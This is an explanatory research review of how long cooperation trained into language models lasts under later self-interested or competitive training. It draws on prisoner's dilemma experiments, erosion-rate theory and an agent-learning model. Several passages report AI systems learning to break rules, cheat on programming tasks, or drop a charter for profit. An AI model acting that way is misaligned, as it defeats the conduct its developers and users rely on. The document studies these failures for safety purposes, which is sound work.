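# How long trained cooperation lasts when a language model is later trained for self-interest or competition

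## What it means for trained cooperation to last

Trained cooperation is a language model's tendency to cooperate, share fairly or follow a code of conduct because its developers trained it to. Developers want this tendency to hold across situations, and one well-behaved answer is weak evidence that it does. Training often continues after the model has learned to cooperate. Later stages may reward it for scoring points in a game, making sales, winning votes or finishing tasks, and some of these rewards work against cooperation.

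Suppose a developer trains a model to cooperate in a two-player game until it does so nine times out of ten. Another team then trains the model further on the same game, rewarding it only for its own score. The cooperation might disappear entirely. Or the model might defect in this game but still share fairly in a different one, or defect everywhere but still say, when asked, that fairness matters. The cooperative habit might also persist somewhere in the network, so that a little more training would bring it back. The cooperation rate alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes, though some should worry a developer much more than others.

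### The prisoner's dilemma

Researchers often study the question in social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Experiments on language models usually drop the story and keep the points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

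| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet over many rounds, so each can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and the game continues after each round with probability p. If the other player always cooperates, it expects 3/(1 − p) points in total. If it always defects, it gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + p/(1 − p). The two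 totals are equal at p = 1/3. When p is higher, always cooperating scores higher than always defecting or alternating between the two moves. With these payoffs, cooperation can therefore be the selfish choice even when the game is expected to be fairly short, provided the other player reciprocates.

Repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply is still to defect, so mutual defection remains stable however long the game lasts. If the players know which round is the last, both should defect in it. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds.

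Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited game theorists in the early 1980s to submit programs to play the repeated game. It won his first tournament, then a second with 63 entrants who had all seen the results of the first. In a close replication twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of fifty. Tennant and colleagues chose it as a training partner because it is forgiving, hard to exploit and easy to interpret.

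A model that cooperates with everyone isn't ideal either. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that rational players will exploit an unconditional cooperator. If a model cooperates less after further training, it may have become greedy, or it may have learned to stop rewarding partners who cheat. To tell which, we have to look at what it does when its partner has just cooperated.

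### Stages of training

A language model learns in stages, each starting from the network the previous one produced. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more selective set of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers, usually in conversations. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

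*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models as well as the finished models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion, under 2 percent as many. The later stages were, in order, training on long documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and RL. Other developers divide training differently, and *midtraining* in particular has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges this and defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final, narrower training.

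Prosocial training, which rewards or demonstrates cooperation, fairness or concern for others, can happen at any of the later stages. In midtraining it consists of documents about the values a model should have. *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, found that a model learned the content of its constitution, the written statement of its intended character, better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chat. The researchers explain this by saying that a model learns facts about the world mostly from documents, while chat mainly teaches it how to use those facts. If that is right, a model could know its constitution thoroughly and still need other training to act on it.

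In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on answers that have already been written, and each training step raises the probability of those words, even if the model would never have produced them itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training strengthens those that score well, so a response the model never tries is never rewarded. The designer influences the result of RL mostly through the scoring rule.

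Small changes to that rule can reverse what the model learns. Under payoff training, meaning RL in which the reward is the model's own score in a game or market, the rewards are those in the table above. One prosocial reward that Tennant and colleagues tried was the sum of both players' points. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6, one-sided defection 4 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating therefore adds two points to the reward whatever the partner does, which removes the dilemma even though the game and the learning algorithm are the same.

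### Selfish first or cooperative first

An experiment can test whether cooperation survives by giving a model prosocial training first and payoff training second. Tennant and colleagues used the reverse order, which tests whether selfishness can be undone, and found that prosocial training partly undid the selfish strategy. Piche and colleagues started from ordinary chat models, which had learned human-like social norms in their earlier training. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all of these models began with higher average scores than greedy play would give, but drifted down to greedy play as each copy trained for its own score.

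When prosocial training overwrites selfishness in the selfish-first order, that doesn't show that cooperation lasts. Cooperation might be the stronger habit, but the same result would appear if the most recent training always determined the model's behavior. In that case, later selfish training would overwrite cooperation just as easily. Only the cooperative-first order, where the selfish training comes second, can distinguish between these explanations.

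The starting point also differs. If the models Piche and colleagues studied are typical, a chat model is already somewhat cooperative before anyone trains it to be selfish. Prosocial training after that may therefore restore earlier behaviour, which could be much easier than teaching new behaviour. The rewards also differ in how consistently they favour one behaviour. A reward for the joint score favours cooperation at every move and with every partner, whereas a reward for the model's own score favours defection in a single round but can favour cooperation over many rounds with a partner who reciprocates. How strongly the second reward discourages cooperation thus depends on the length of the game and on the opponent, so a result from one setting may not carry over to another.

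Conversely, if payoff training removes cooperation from a model, that shows little about whether prosocial training could restore it or how hard that would be.

### Four measures of durability

To measure how much trained cooperation lasts, we need to compare the trained model with an untreated one, which never had the prosocial training, because later training can change both. Suppose a model cooperates in 20 percent of rounds at first, 90 percent after prosocial training and 60 percent after further training. Measured against its own starting point, it has kept 40 of the 70 points it gained, or 57 percent. But if the same further training would have lowered the untreated model from 20 to 5 percent, the gap between the two models has shrunk only from 70 points to 55, and nearly four fifths of the effect survives. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*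 (2026), a study of methods for stopping models from following cues in their prompts, shows how much this correction can matter. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the treated Gemma models had lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement. Once the researchers subtracted the original model's own drift, the loss was indistinguishable from zero for every method.

A small amount of contrary training, meaning training that rewards or demonstrates the opposite of what came before, can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, based on egalitarian principles. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which obeying the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later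 conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. In a parallel run, they replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13 percent. Because this compares two versions of the same final stage, it does not show a model losing an established habit.

How well earlier training appears to last also depends on how much later training the model has had when it is tested. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded models for breaking rules that earlier training had taught them. In one of their two settings, the earlier training slowed the shift to rule-breaking but didn't prevent it. The partial protection visible halfway through had almost disappeared by the end.

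Lasting also means surviving outside the situations used in training. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, though the documents covered them. In a run where every example favoured the charter, the large model followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time, against 19 percent for a model that had never seen the documents. In a smaller model the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The good behaviour therefore spread, but only weakly. Bad behaviour can be limited in the same way. Khursheed and colleagues found that models that had character training and then learned to cheat on programming tasks still cheated less on very different tasks than a model without the character training. Tests confined to the training situations can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Kutasov and colleagues could suppress misconduct by training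 on scenarios close to their test, but their broader audits showed no matching improvement.

Last, a model may go on stating values that it no longer acts on. Baines and colleagues' two charter-trained models followed the charter 90 percent and 13 percent of the time, but they discussed and endorsed it at roughly equal rates in conversation. Asking them about their principles would not have revealed which one followed it more often. Such endorsement seems to be very weak evidence that cooperation has lasted, since it shows little more than that the model has retained the charter's content.

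### Suppressing a behaviour and erasing it

A model that stops cooperating may have lost the ability to cooperate, or it may have kept the ability but stopped using it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed these two changes separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small model on English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French began to decay only around step 100. When they reintroduced French before this decay began, the model recovered it immediately. Afterwards, it was much less able to relearn French.

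Their experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why suppressing a behavior and erasing the knowledge behind it take different amounts of time. Training a network to stop producing something pushes its weights steadily in one direction, so the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Only random jitter in the updates seems to damage the underlying knowledge. This jitter mostly cancels out, and the number of steps it takes to do damage grows with the inverse square of the learning rate. At a third of the learning rate, suppression takes three times as many steps and erasure takes nine times as many.

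How far this carries over to cooperation is uncertain. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and mainly cases where the new data are narrower than the old. Payoff training is RL, and it can reward the opposite of the earlier behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) still offers some support. In that study, researchers altered a model's weights to change its behaviour and then fine-tuned it. Even where the original behaviour largely returned, fine-tuning had reversed an average of 0.4 percent of the alteration, and never more than 2 percent, so it had worked around the alteration rather than removing it.

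Elsewhere in machine learning, *unlearning* often means removing knowledge from a model. Tennant and colleagues use it for a change in which principles take priority when the model decides. That sense fits here because a model that unlearns selfishness still retains the knowledge of how to defect. It may therefore take little training to restore cooperation that payoff training has suppressed, or selfishness that prosocial training has suppressed. One way to test this is to retrain the lost behaviour and compare the time it takes with the time needed by a model that never had it.

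## Theory: how quickly reward should undo a learned disposition

Suppose a model faces one decision with two actions, cooperate and defect, and cooperates with probability p. We can then calculate exactly how fast later training changes p, and the speed depends very heavily on the kind of training. A real language model is far more complicated, since it writes its answers token by token and uses the same weights in every situation. The calculation illustrates how much the kind of training matters, but it doesn't predict how many steps a real model would need.

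### One decision and two actions

Training acts most directly on the log-odds of cooperating, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model cooperates. L is 0 for a model that cooperates half the time, and about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 for one that cooperates 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. The payoff gap, Δ, is the number of points by which defecting beats cooperating. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, Δ is 1 whatever the partner does.

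Policy-gradient RL, the family that includes most RL methods for language models, moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. A small rise in L raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and each unit of p costs Δ in expected reward. With a learning rate of η, the log-odds therefore change at the rate

dL/dt = −ηΔp(1 − p).

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of defection instead raises the logarithm of their probability, ln(1 − p). This gives

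dL/dt = −ηp.

When Δ is 1, the two rates differ only by the factor 1 − p, the probability that the model defects. Unlike imitation, RL requires the model to produce a defection that can be rewarded, which takes about a thousand attempts if the model cooperates 99.9 percent of the time.

The time for p to reach 0.5 from a starting log-odds of L is (2L + e^L − e^(−L))/(ηΔ) for RL and (L + 1 − e^(−L))/η for imitation. The table leaves out the learning rate and the payoff gap, so the number of training steps is the table value divided by the learning rate and, for plain RL, also by the payoff gap.

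| Starting p | Plain RL | RL with rewards divided by their spread | Imitating defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |

Under plain RL, each extra nine in the starting probability multiplies the time by roughly ten, while under imitation it adds about 2.4 units. RL takes 1,013 units from p = 0.999, and the first 905 only bring p down to 0.99. A developer would see almost no change for nearly nine tenths of the run and then a rapid collapse, so a flat curve in a short experiment is weak evidence that cooperation will last.

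The remaining cooperation also disappears slowly. Reducing it from 50 percent to 1 percent takes another 108 units of RL. Imitation takes almost as long, 103 units, because it slows down once the model gives the examples a high probability.

Imitation followed by RL is much faster than RL alone. From p = 0.999, 4.8 units of imitation bring p to 0.9, and RL with a payoff gap of 1 then needs 13 more, for a total of 18. RL alone needs 1,013. A few demonstrations of defection before RL could therefore damage cooperation far more than their number suggests.

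The same equations apply when the order of training is reversed. If the reward is the players' joint score, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting. Plain RL should then undo a selfish habit in half the time that payoff training takes to undo an equally strong cooperative one.

### Why RL is slow to find a rare action

The gap between RL and imitation extends beyond this example. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the gradient of the imitation objective as a series. The k-th term is 1/k times the gradient of the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and ordinary RL keeps only the first term. In the two-action case, where success means defecting, the terms are proportional to 1, p, p² and so on. At p = 0.999, RL's term is a thousandth of the sum.

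*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt contributes almost nothing to RL when the rewards for the model's answers to it barely vary, even if those answers are far from the best ones. This applies to a model that nearly always cooperates, since nearly all its answers earn the same reward. The result also covers PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Optimizers that rescale each update don't remove the problem, because the prompt still contributes little compared with prompts whose rewards vary more.

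With more than two actions, the delay can be longer still. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, where the starting policy takes one of the two inferior actions 94 percent of the time. When the best action started at 5 percent and the other inferior action at 1 percent, training came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When these two starting probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards the other inferior action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. A model under payoff training might similarly settle for a long time on a partly selfish strategy before finding the most profitable one.

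Much current RL on language models uses GRPO, which narrows the gap. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two actions and a large group, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)), so the log-odds change at the rate −η√(p(1 − p)). The middle column of the table follows from this rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the general pattern. Plain policy gradients perform gradient ascent on the probability of a rewarded answer, GRPO on roughly the arcsine of its square root, and imitation of rewarded answers on its logarithm.

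The GRPO rate does not depend on the payoff gap. If nothing else affects the reward, a temptation worth a tenth of a point should erode cooperation as fast as one worth ten points. Developers using GRPO should probably not rely on weak selfish incentives doing little harm.

The GRPO figures assume large groups. With groups of eight and p = 0.999, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a defection, and the rest produce no update. This raises the time from 63 to a little under 400. A trainer can match the speed of imitation by sampling until a defection appears and training on that, but at this starting point finding each one takes about 1,000 samples.

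### A forecast from the start of RL

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation to real training runs. Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is its language model, with 501 billion parameters. The report borrows from population genetics and treats a behaviour as a variant that spreads or dies out. Two quantities determine its course. The first is prevalence, π, the fraction of the model's sampled answers that show the behaviour. The second is selective advantage, g, which measures how far the rewards of those answers lie above the rewards of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The log-odds of the behaviour then follow

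dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π),

where κη is a single constant for the training recipe. A behaviour with positive g spreads, one with negative g shrinks, and one with g near zero stays at the prevalence it had after supervised fine-tuning.

If the reward depends only on the behaviour, g grows as the behaviour's frequency approaches 0 or 100 percent, which restores the faster GRPO rate. In most real tasks, however, rewards also vary for many unrelated reasons. The selective advantage of cooperating or defecting may then be small and fairly constant, in which case the slower p(1 − p) law would apply again.

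Reflection measured prevalence and selective advantage before RL began, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. It fitted the constant on one completed run and reused it for the others. A companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to the remaining spread within groups, predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. An alternative predictor, the starting model's performance when given several attempts at each task, had a correlation of only 0.46.

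These 318 runs test the equation for reward, and there is less evidence for the behaviour equation. The behaviour equation forecast whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and the company used such forecasts to suppress template-heavy answers and needless formatting, which are habits of style. It is unknown whether the equation works as well for a disposition to share fairly, although nothing in it depends on what the behaviour is.

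Beam's training also gives an example of the search problem. The company wanted the model to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, but the starting model almost never declined, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. The team therefore fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, 66 percent of them abstentions, before using RL.

### When payoff training favours cooperation

So far, this section has covered how quickly reward undoes cooperation when defecting always earns more points. In a repeated game, defecting may not earn more, and in training this depends on w, the weight that the learner gives to points in the next round relative to points in this one.

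Against tit-for-tat, w has the same role as the chance of another round had earlier, so cooperation is the best reply when w is at least one third.

The size of the pressure changes too. Over a whole game against tit-for-tat, always cooperating beats always defecting by (3w − 1)/(1 − w) points. This is −1 at w = 0, the one-round temptation to defect. It is +1 at w = 0.5, an equal pressure to cooperate, and +17 at w = 0.9. Under plain RL, payoff training with a long horizon and a reciprocating partner should therefore strengthen cooperation much faster than one-round training would remove it.

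Partners who don't reciprocate favor defection. With these payoffs, a player who always cooperates earns 1 point less per round than one who always defects, whether their partners always defect or always cooperate. If a fraction q of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest ignore what the player does, always cooperating earns more than always defecting only when w × q is greater than one third. At w = 0.9, more than about 37 percent of partners must reciprocate.

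Some ordinary design choices can therefore determine the result before training starts. If the trainer credits each move only with the points from that round, w is zero even in a hundred-round game. If the partner is a copy that is also learning to defect, q falls during training, which may partly explain why the models of Piche and colleagues drifted to greedy play. Once both players nearly always defect, cooperation becomes so rare that RL has trouble finding it.

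### An agent that counts its experience

In the equations so far, the speed at which a model stops cooperating depends only on its present behaviour. Two models that both cooperate 99.9 percent of the time would lose the habit at the same speed, even if one had received ten times as much prosocial training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a learner for which the amount of past training matters.

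Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, for example between sending a document that someone has urgently asked for and withholding it because it is confidential. After each occasion the agent learns which of the two the environment rewarded, and it keeps a separate count for each kind of situation. If the situation has come up n times and the environment rewarded the task on k of them, the agent chooses the task with probability

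(α + k)/(α + β + n).

The constants α and β act like counts of imaginary observations made before any experience, where α observations favour the task and β favour conduct. The formula gives the mean, after updating on the data, of a Beta distribution, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown frequency.

Brennan and colleagues use selection among copies to justify frequency matching, even though an agent would earn more by always choosing the more frequently rewarded action. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time and conduct the rest, all copies of an agent face the same outcome, and only the copies that chose correctly survive. If every copy chooses the task, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A line that sends 80 percent of its copies to the task grows fastest in the long run, though each copy is right only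 68 percent of the time. The argument depends on shared, all-or-nothing outcomes. If each copy faces its own independent outcome, always choosing the more frequently rewarded action is best.

With α = β = 1, the agent's probability of breaking the rule starts at one half. After 10 occasions in a situation where humans reward only conduct, it falls to 1/12, or 8 percent. The developers then move the agent to a sandbox, a training environment that rewards only task completion. After 5 occasions there, the probability is 6/17, or 35 percent, and after 10 it is 11/22, back to one half. If the agent had instead started with 100 occasions of human reward, 10 sandbox occasions would raise the probability only to 11/112, about 10 percent, and it would take 100 to reach one half. Brennan and colleagues call the number of earlier occasions the depth of socialization. Reversal takes proportionally longer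 with depth because old observations never lose weight, so new ones have to match them in number.

The first violation comes much sooner than the reversal. With depth D, the chance of a violation after n sandbox occasions is about n/D, and these chances add up to roughly n²/(2D). A violation therefore becomes likely once n is around the square root of D. For depths of 10, 100 and 1,000, the median first violation comes after 4, 12 and 37 occasions. Running many copies divides the wait by about the square root of their number. A developer who measured only the majority behaviour would miss these early violations.

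Finite memory removes most of the protection that earlier experience gives. Suppose that after each occasion the agent moves its probability of obeying the rule a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Then 7 sandbox occasions are enough to bring that probability to one half, however much human experience the agent has had. Such an agent can look exactly like one that counts all its experience. If both obey the rule 99.9 percent of the time, a counting agent with equal priors, and therefore a depth of 998, takes 998 sandbox occasions to reverse, while the forgetful agent takes 7.

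Plain RL from the same starting point takes about 1,013 units of time, close to the counting agent's 998, but the two are slow for different reasons. Accumulated evidence slows the counting agent, while the RL model is slow because it seldom tries the alternative. Demonstrations can end the RL model's delay almost immediately.

Forgetting helps when the right behaviour changes over time, because an agent that gives old and new evidence equal weight adapts too slowly.

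### Small networks with and without replay

Neural networks don't keep counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether small ones would behave the same way. Their environment had 144 situations, which differed in how much was at stake for the task and for the rule. In 60 of them, humans rewarded only conduct. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm, to learn to repeat their own successful actions.

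Each type trained either without replay, using only the newest observation at every update, or with full replay, using observations drawn at random from its entire history. Both conditions had the same number of updates and the same number of examples per update. All the networks first spent 20,000 rounds in the human environment, encountering each situation about 139 times, and then 3,000 rounds in a sandbox.

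Without replay, the prediction networks' probability of breaking the rule in the 60 situations rose from below 0.007 to 0.999 within 500 sandbox rounds, or about 3.5 encounters with each situation. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth made little difference. With full replay, the probability was only 0.12 after all 3,000 rounds, close to the counting agent's 0.13.

The REINFORCE network without replay also ended up always choosing the task, but it took several times as long as the prediction networks. The two-action calculation would suggest that prediction networks change faster, because they learn from the correct answer whatever they would have chosen themselves. With full replay, the REINFORCE network's probability of a violation never rose above 0.0001.

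Longer training in the human environment slowed reversal only when the prediction network used replay. After about 14, 139 and 1,389 encounters per situation in that environment, the network with full replay took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox encounters to reverse. The network without replay took one encounter each time.

At the end of the sandbox phase, 20,000 of the 23,000 observations in the networks' history, or 87 percent, still came from the human environment, so the networks with full replay were still training mostly on rewards for good conduct. Their success suggests that a large amount of continued prosocial training can outweigh a smaller amount of contrary training, but it does not show that a disposition can resist contrary training by itself. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for sales may not have the original data needed for replay, or may not want to use it.

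Replay preserved the bad habit when the order of training was reversed. Networks trained first for 2,000 rounds in the sandbox, meeting each situation about 14 times, and then for 20,000 rounds in the human environment. With full replay, the prediction network still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time at the end. The counting formula gives nearly the same figure, (1 + 14)/(2 + 14 + 139). Without replay, the violation rate fell below 10 percent within about 30 rounds. In this theory, then, cooperation has no special advantage over selfishness, because whichever is learned first persists if the learner retains its early experience and is replaced if it doesn't.

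None of these networks was a language model, and Brennan and colleagues say it is an open question whether language models behave the same way. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The counting agent treats each situation separately, while a language model can generalise from one situation to many others, and Baines and colleagues reversed a charter-trained model's behaviour with only 164 contrary examples. The counting agent is also always shown which action would have been rewarded, whereas a language model under payoff training usually receives only the score for the action it took. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment that would directly test whether depth matters by training an open language model in both orders, with and without replay, and varying the length of each phase.

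### Learned conduct and fixed prohibitions

If later rewards can undo what a model has learned, a developer might prefer to rule some actions out. In the counting model, a prohibition is the extreme case of a strong prior. When humans never reward breaking the rule, an agent with α = β = 1 breaks it 4.5 times on average over 139 occasions. Raising β to 10,000 reduces this to 0.014, and an infinite β reduces it to zero. A strong prior also slows reversal in a sandbox. After 100 occasions in the human environment, the agent with β = 10,000 needs about 10,100 sandbox occasions to reverse, compared with 100 for the agent with β = 1.

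An agent can also be nearly certain in a way that gives no such protection. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that is 99 percent sure the environment never rewards breaking the rule and has an open mind otherwise. In the human environment, it breaks the rule an average of about 0.01 times in 139 occasions. But a single reward for the task in the sandbox refutes its belief, and from then on it is exactly as easy to corrupt as the agent with the weak prior. Good behaviour before contrary training therefore doesn't show which kind of near-certainty an agent has.

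A fixed penalty for violations has a different weakness. An agent that gives any weight to the task's value will almost certainly break the rule if the task is valuable enough. The counting agent responds to how often the environment rewards an action and ignores how much is at stake. The REINFORCE networks, which had to generalize, fell in between. They kept the rule perfectly at the stakes they had trained on, but when the researchers doubled the highest task stakes, before any sandbox training, the networks chose the task with probability 0.83 without replay and 0.69 with it.

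A prohibition does harm when the rule is wrong. The model makes the harsh assumption that an agent leaves no copies after a wrong choice. If humans reward the forbidden action 5 percent of the time, an agent that can never take it therefore dies out after 20 occasions on average. A strong prior does hardly better. A deployment of 100 copies survives 139 occasions with probability 0.92 when the prior is weak (β = 1) and 0.001 when it is strong (β = 10,000). Brennan and colleagues conclude that prohibitions suit situations where the right conduct is well established and violations are very harmful, and that learning suits the rest.

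For cooperation, this seems to be a reason against a general ban on defecting. Such a ban would make the model an unconditional cooperator, which other players can exploit. A ban on defecting first would avoid that, but it would still be a mistake in a game where the partner is certain to defect.

It is also unclear how a developer could give a language model a true prohibition, which in the theory means that the forbidden action has a probability of exactly zero and no later reward can raise it. Instructing the model to refuse doesn't guarantee this, and training it on refusals at most makes the action very unlikely. Software outside the model that blocks the action comes closer, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change that software.

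## Experiments that train selfishness first and cooperation second

Tennant and colleagues tested whether prosocial training can undo a selfish strategy. They rewarded a language model for its own points during the first half of training, then switched to a prosocial reward for the second half. The model learned to cooperate, though less than models given prosocial rewards from the start. Several details of the set-up probably made this change easier, and others make it unclear how thoroughly the model changed.

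### The game and the model

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google with about two billion parameters. Each prompt gave the payoff table shown earlier and both players' moves in the previous round, then asked which action would earn the model the highest possible score. The prompt never mentioned cooperation, defection or the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers labelled the two moves *action1* (cooperate) and *action2* (defect) so that the model would be less likely to repeat what it had learned about the game in pretraining. They capped answers at two tokens, enough to name a move but not to reason about it.

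Before training, the model usually failed to name either move in this format, so we don't know how cooperative it was to begin with. Each reward included a penalty of 6 points for any other answer to correct this, and the model spent part of its early training learning how to answer.

Tennant and colleagues trained the model using PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 5 percent of the model's parameters. Each of the 1,000 episodes in a run began with randomly chosen previous moves. The model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat, or three against a second language model that was learning at the same time, and its weights were updated after those rounds. Every experiment was run with five random seeds.

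### Four rewards

Let *m* be the model's points in a round and *o* its partner's points. Let *v* be 1 if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the four rewards and shows which move each favours, and by how much, if only the current round counts.

| Reward | Formula | Partner has just cooperated | Partner has just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
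| Game | m | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Deontological | −3v | Cooperate, by 3 | Neither |
| Utilitarian | m + o | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Game + deontological | m − 3v | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

The names come from moral philosophy. Deontologists judge an act by whether it follows a norm, in this case "do not defect against a cooperator", while utilitarians judge it by the total welfare it produces.

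The paper's description suggests that each answer earned only the reward from its own round, and the results support this reading. Models trained on the game reward against tit-for-tat ended up defecting nearly 100 percent of the time, although over a five-round episode, cooperating throughout would have earned at least 12 points and defecting throughout at most 8. The experiment therefore trained models to be selfish within a single round, and it can't show what payoff training does to a model that also takes later rewards into account.

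The prosocial rewards also had roughly the effects predicted in the table. Under the deontological reward, the model learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. During training it also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the reward did not require this. Under the utilitarian reward, the model reached mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent.

With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and learned not to defect against a cooperator. This reward in effect reinforces copying the partner's last move. Two players who do this, starting from random moves, will cooperate half the time on average, so we should expect this figure from a model that had learned the rule well.

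Against another learning model, the game and deontological rewards gave similar results to before, but the other two rewards produced slightly more defection.

### Changing the reward halfway

In the switched runs, the model trained on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on either the deontological or the utilitarian reward for another 500. Against tit-for-tat, the second phase contained only 2,500 rewarded moves.

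Tennant and colleagues report that the models unlearned the selfish strategy "to some extent" against both kinds of opponent. They plot the moves but don't give rates in the text. Cooperation during training stayed lower than in the purely prosocial runs, and the researchers attribute this to the shorter prosocial phase.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the purely prosocial models had 1,000 episodes of prosocial reward and the switched models had only 500. The result would look the same if the selfish phase had left a lasting resistance to cooperation. It would be fairer to compare the switched models with purely prosocial ones at episode 500. Even then, the switched models would have a small advantage because they would have already learned to answer in the right format.

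Cooperation probably had not become very rare by episode 500, given how quickly the model changed. If the model had almost never cooperated, RL would have had almost nothing to reward, and 2,500 moves could easily have been too few. PPO's penalty for drifting from the original model may have helped keep cooperation from becoming rare by discouraging the model from becoming completely certain of one answer.

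After training, the researchers tested each model in ten five-round games, using the new labels *action3* and *action4*. The switched models played much like the purely prosocial ones, even though the gap between them had been larger in training. One possible reason is that the opponent in the main tests moved at random, so it did not retaliate. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, so a model that still defects occasionally, and responds in kind, can get stuck in a run of defections.

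Some effects of the selfish training seem to have remained. In one test, the prompt mentioned a game and the partner's last move but gave no payoffs. Models trained only with the deontological reward returned cooperation more often than chance. Models trained with the game reward and then the deontological reward returned defection more often than chance, as the purely selfish models did. Models trained with the game reward and then the utilitarian reward returned cooperation, as the purely utilitarian models did.

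The table of rewards suggests why. After the partner has defected, the deontological reward is the same for both moves, so it does not discourage further defection there. It discourages defection only after the partner has cooperated, which is uncommon at first. If the random opening moves are evenly split, a model that always defects against tit-for-tat will face a partner that has just cooperated in only about one round in five. The utilitarian reward, by contrast, favours cooperation in every round. One test prompt is weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that later training mostly removes the selfish choices it penalizes.

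### Habits tied to labels

It is uncertain how much of what these models learned was about cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of *action1* and *action2* at test, the selfish models looked very moral and the prosocial ones looked less moral. The models had learned to prefer a particular label, and they kept choosing it after its meaning changed.

The new labels didn't fully solve this problem, because *action3* still meant cooperate and came first, so a model could pass by choosing the lower number. A move's position in the payoff table mattered too. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns, the selfish models cooperated about as often as they had defected before, apparently because the cooperative move was now where defection had been.

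Another reason for caution is that the utilitarian models had learned the move that produced a high joint score in training rather than the goal of raising the joint score. One of the test games pays each player 4 points if both choose the move labelled as defection and 1 point if both choose the one labelled as cooperation, so a model should defect to get the highest joint score. The utilitarian models nearly always cooperated.

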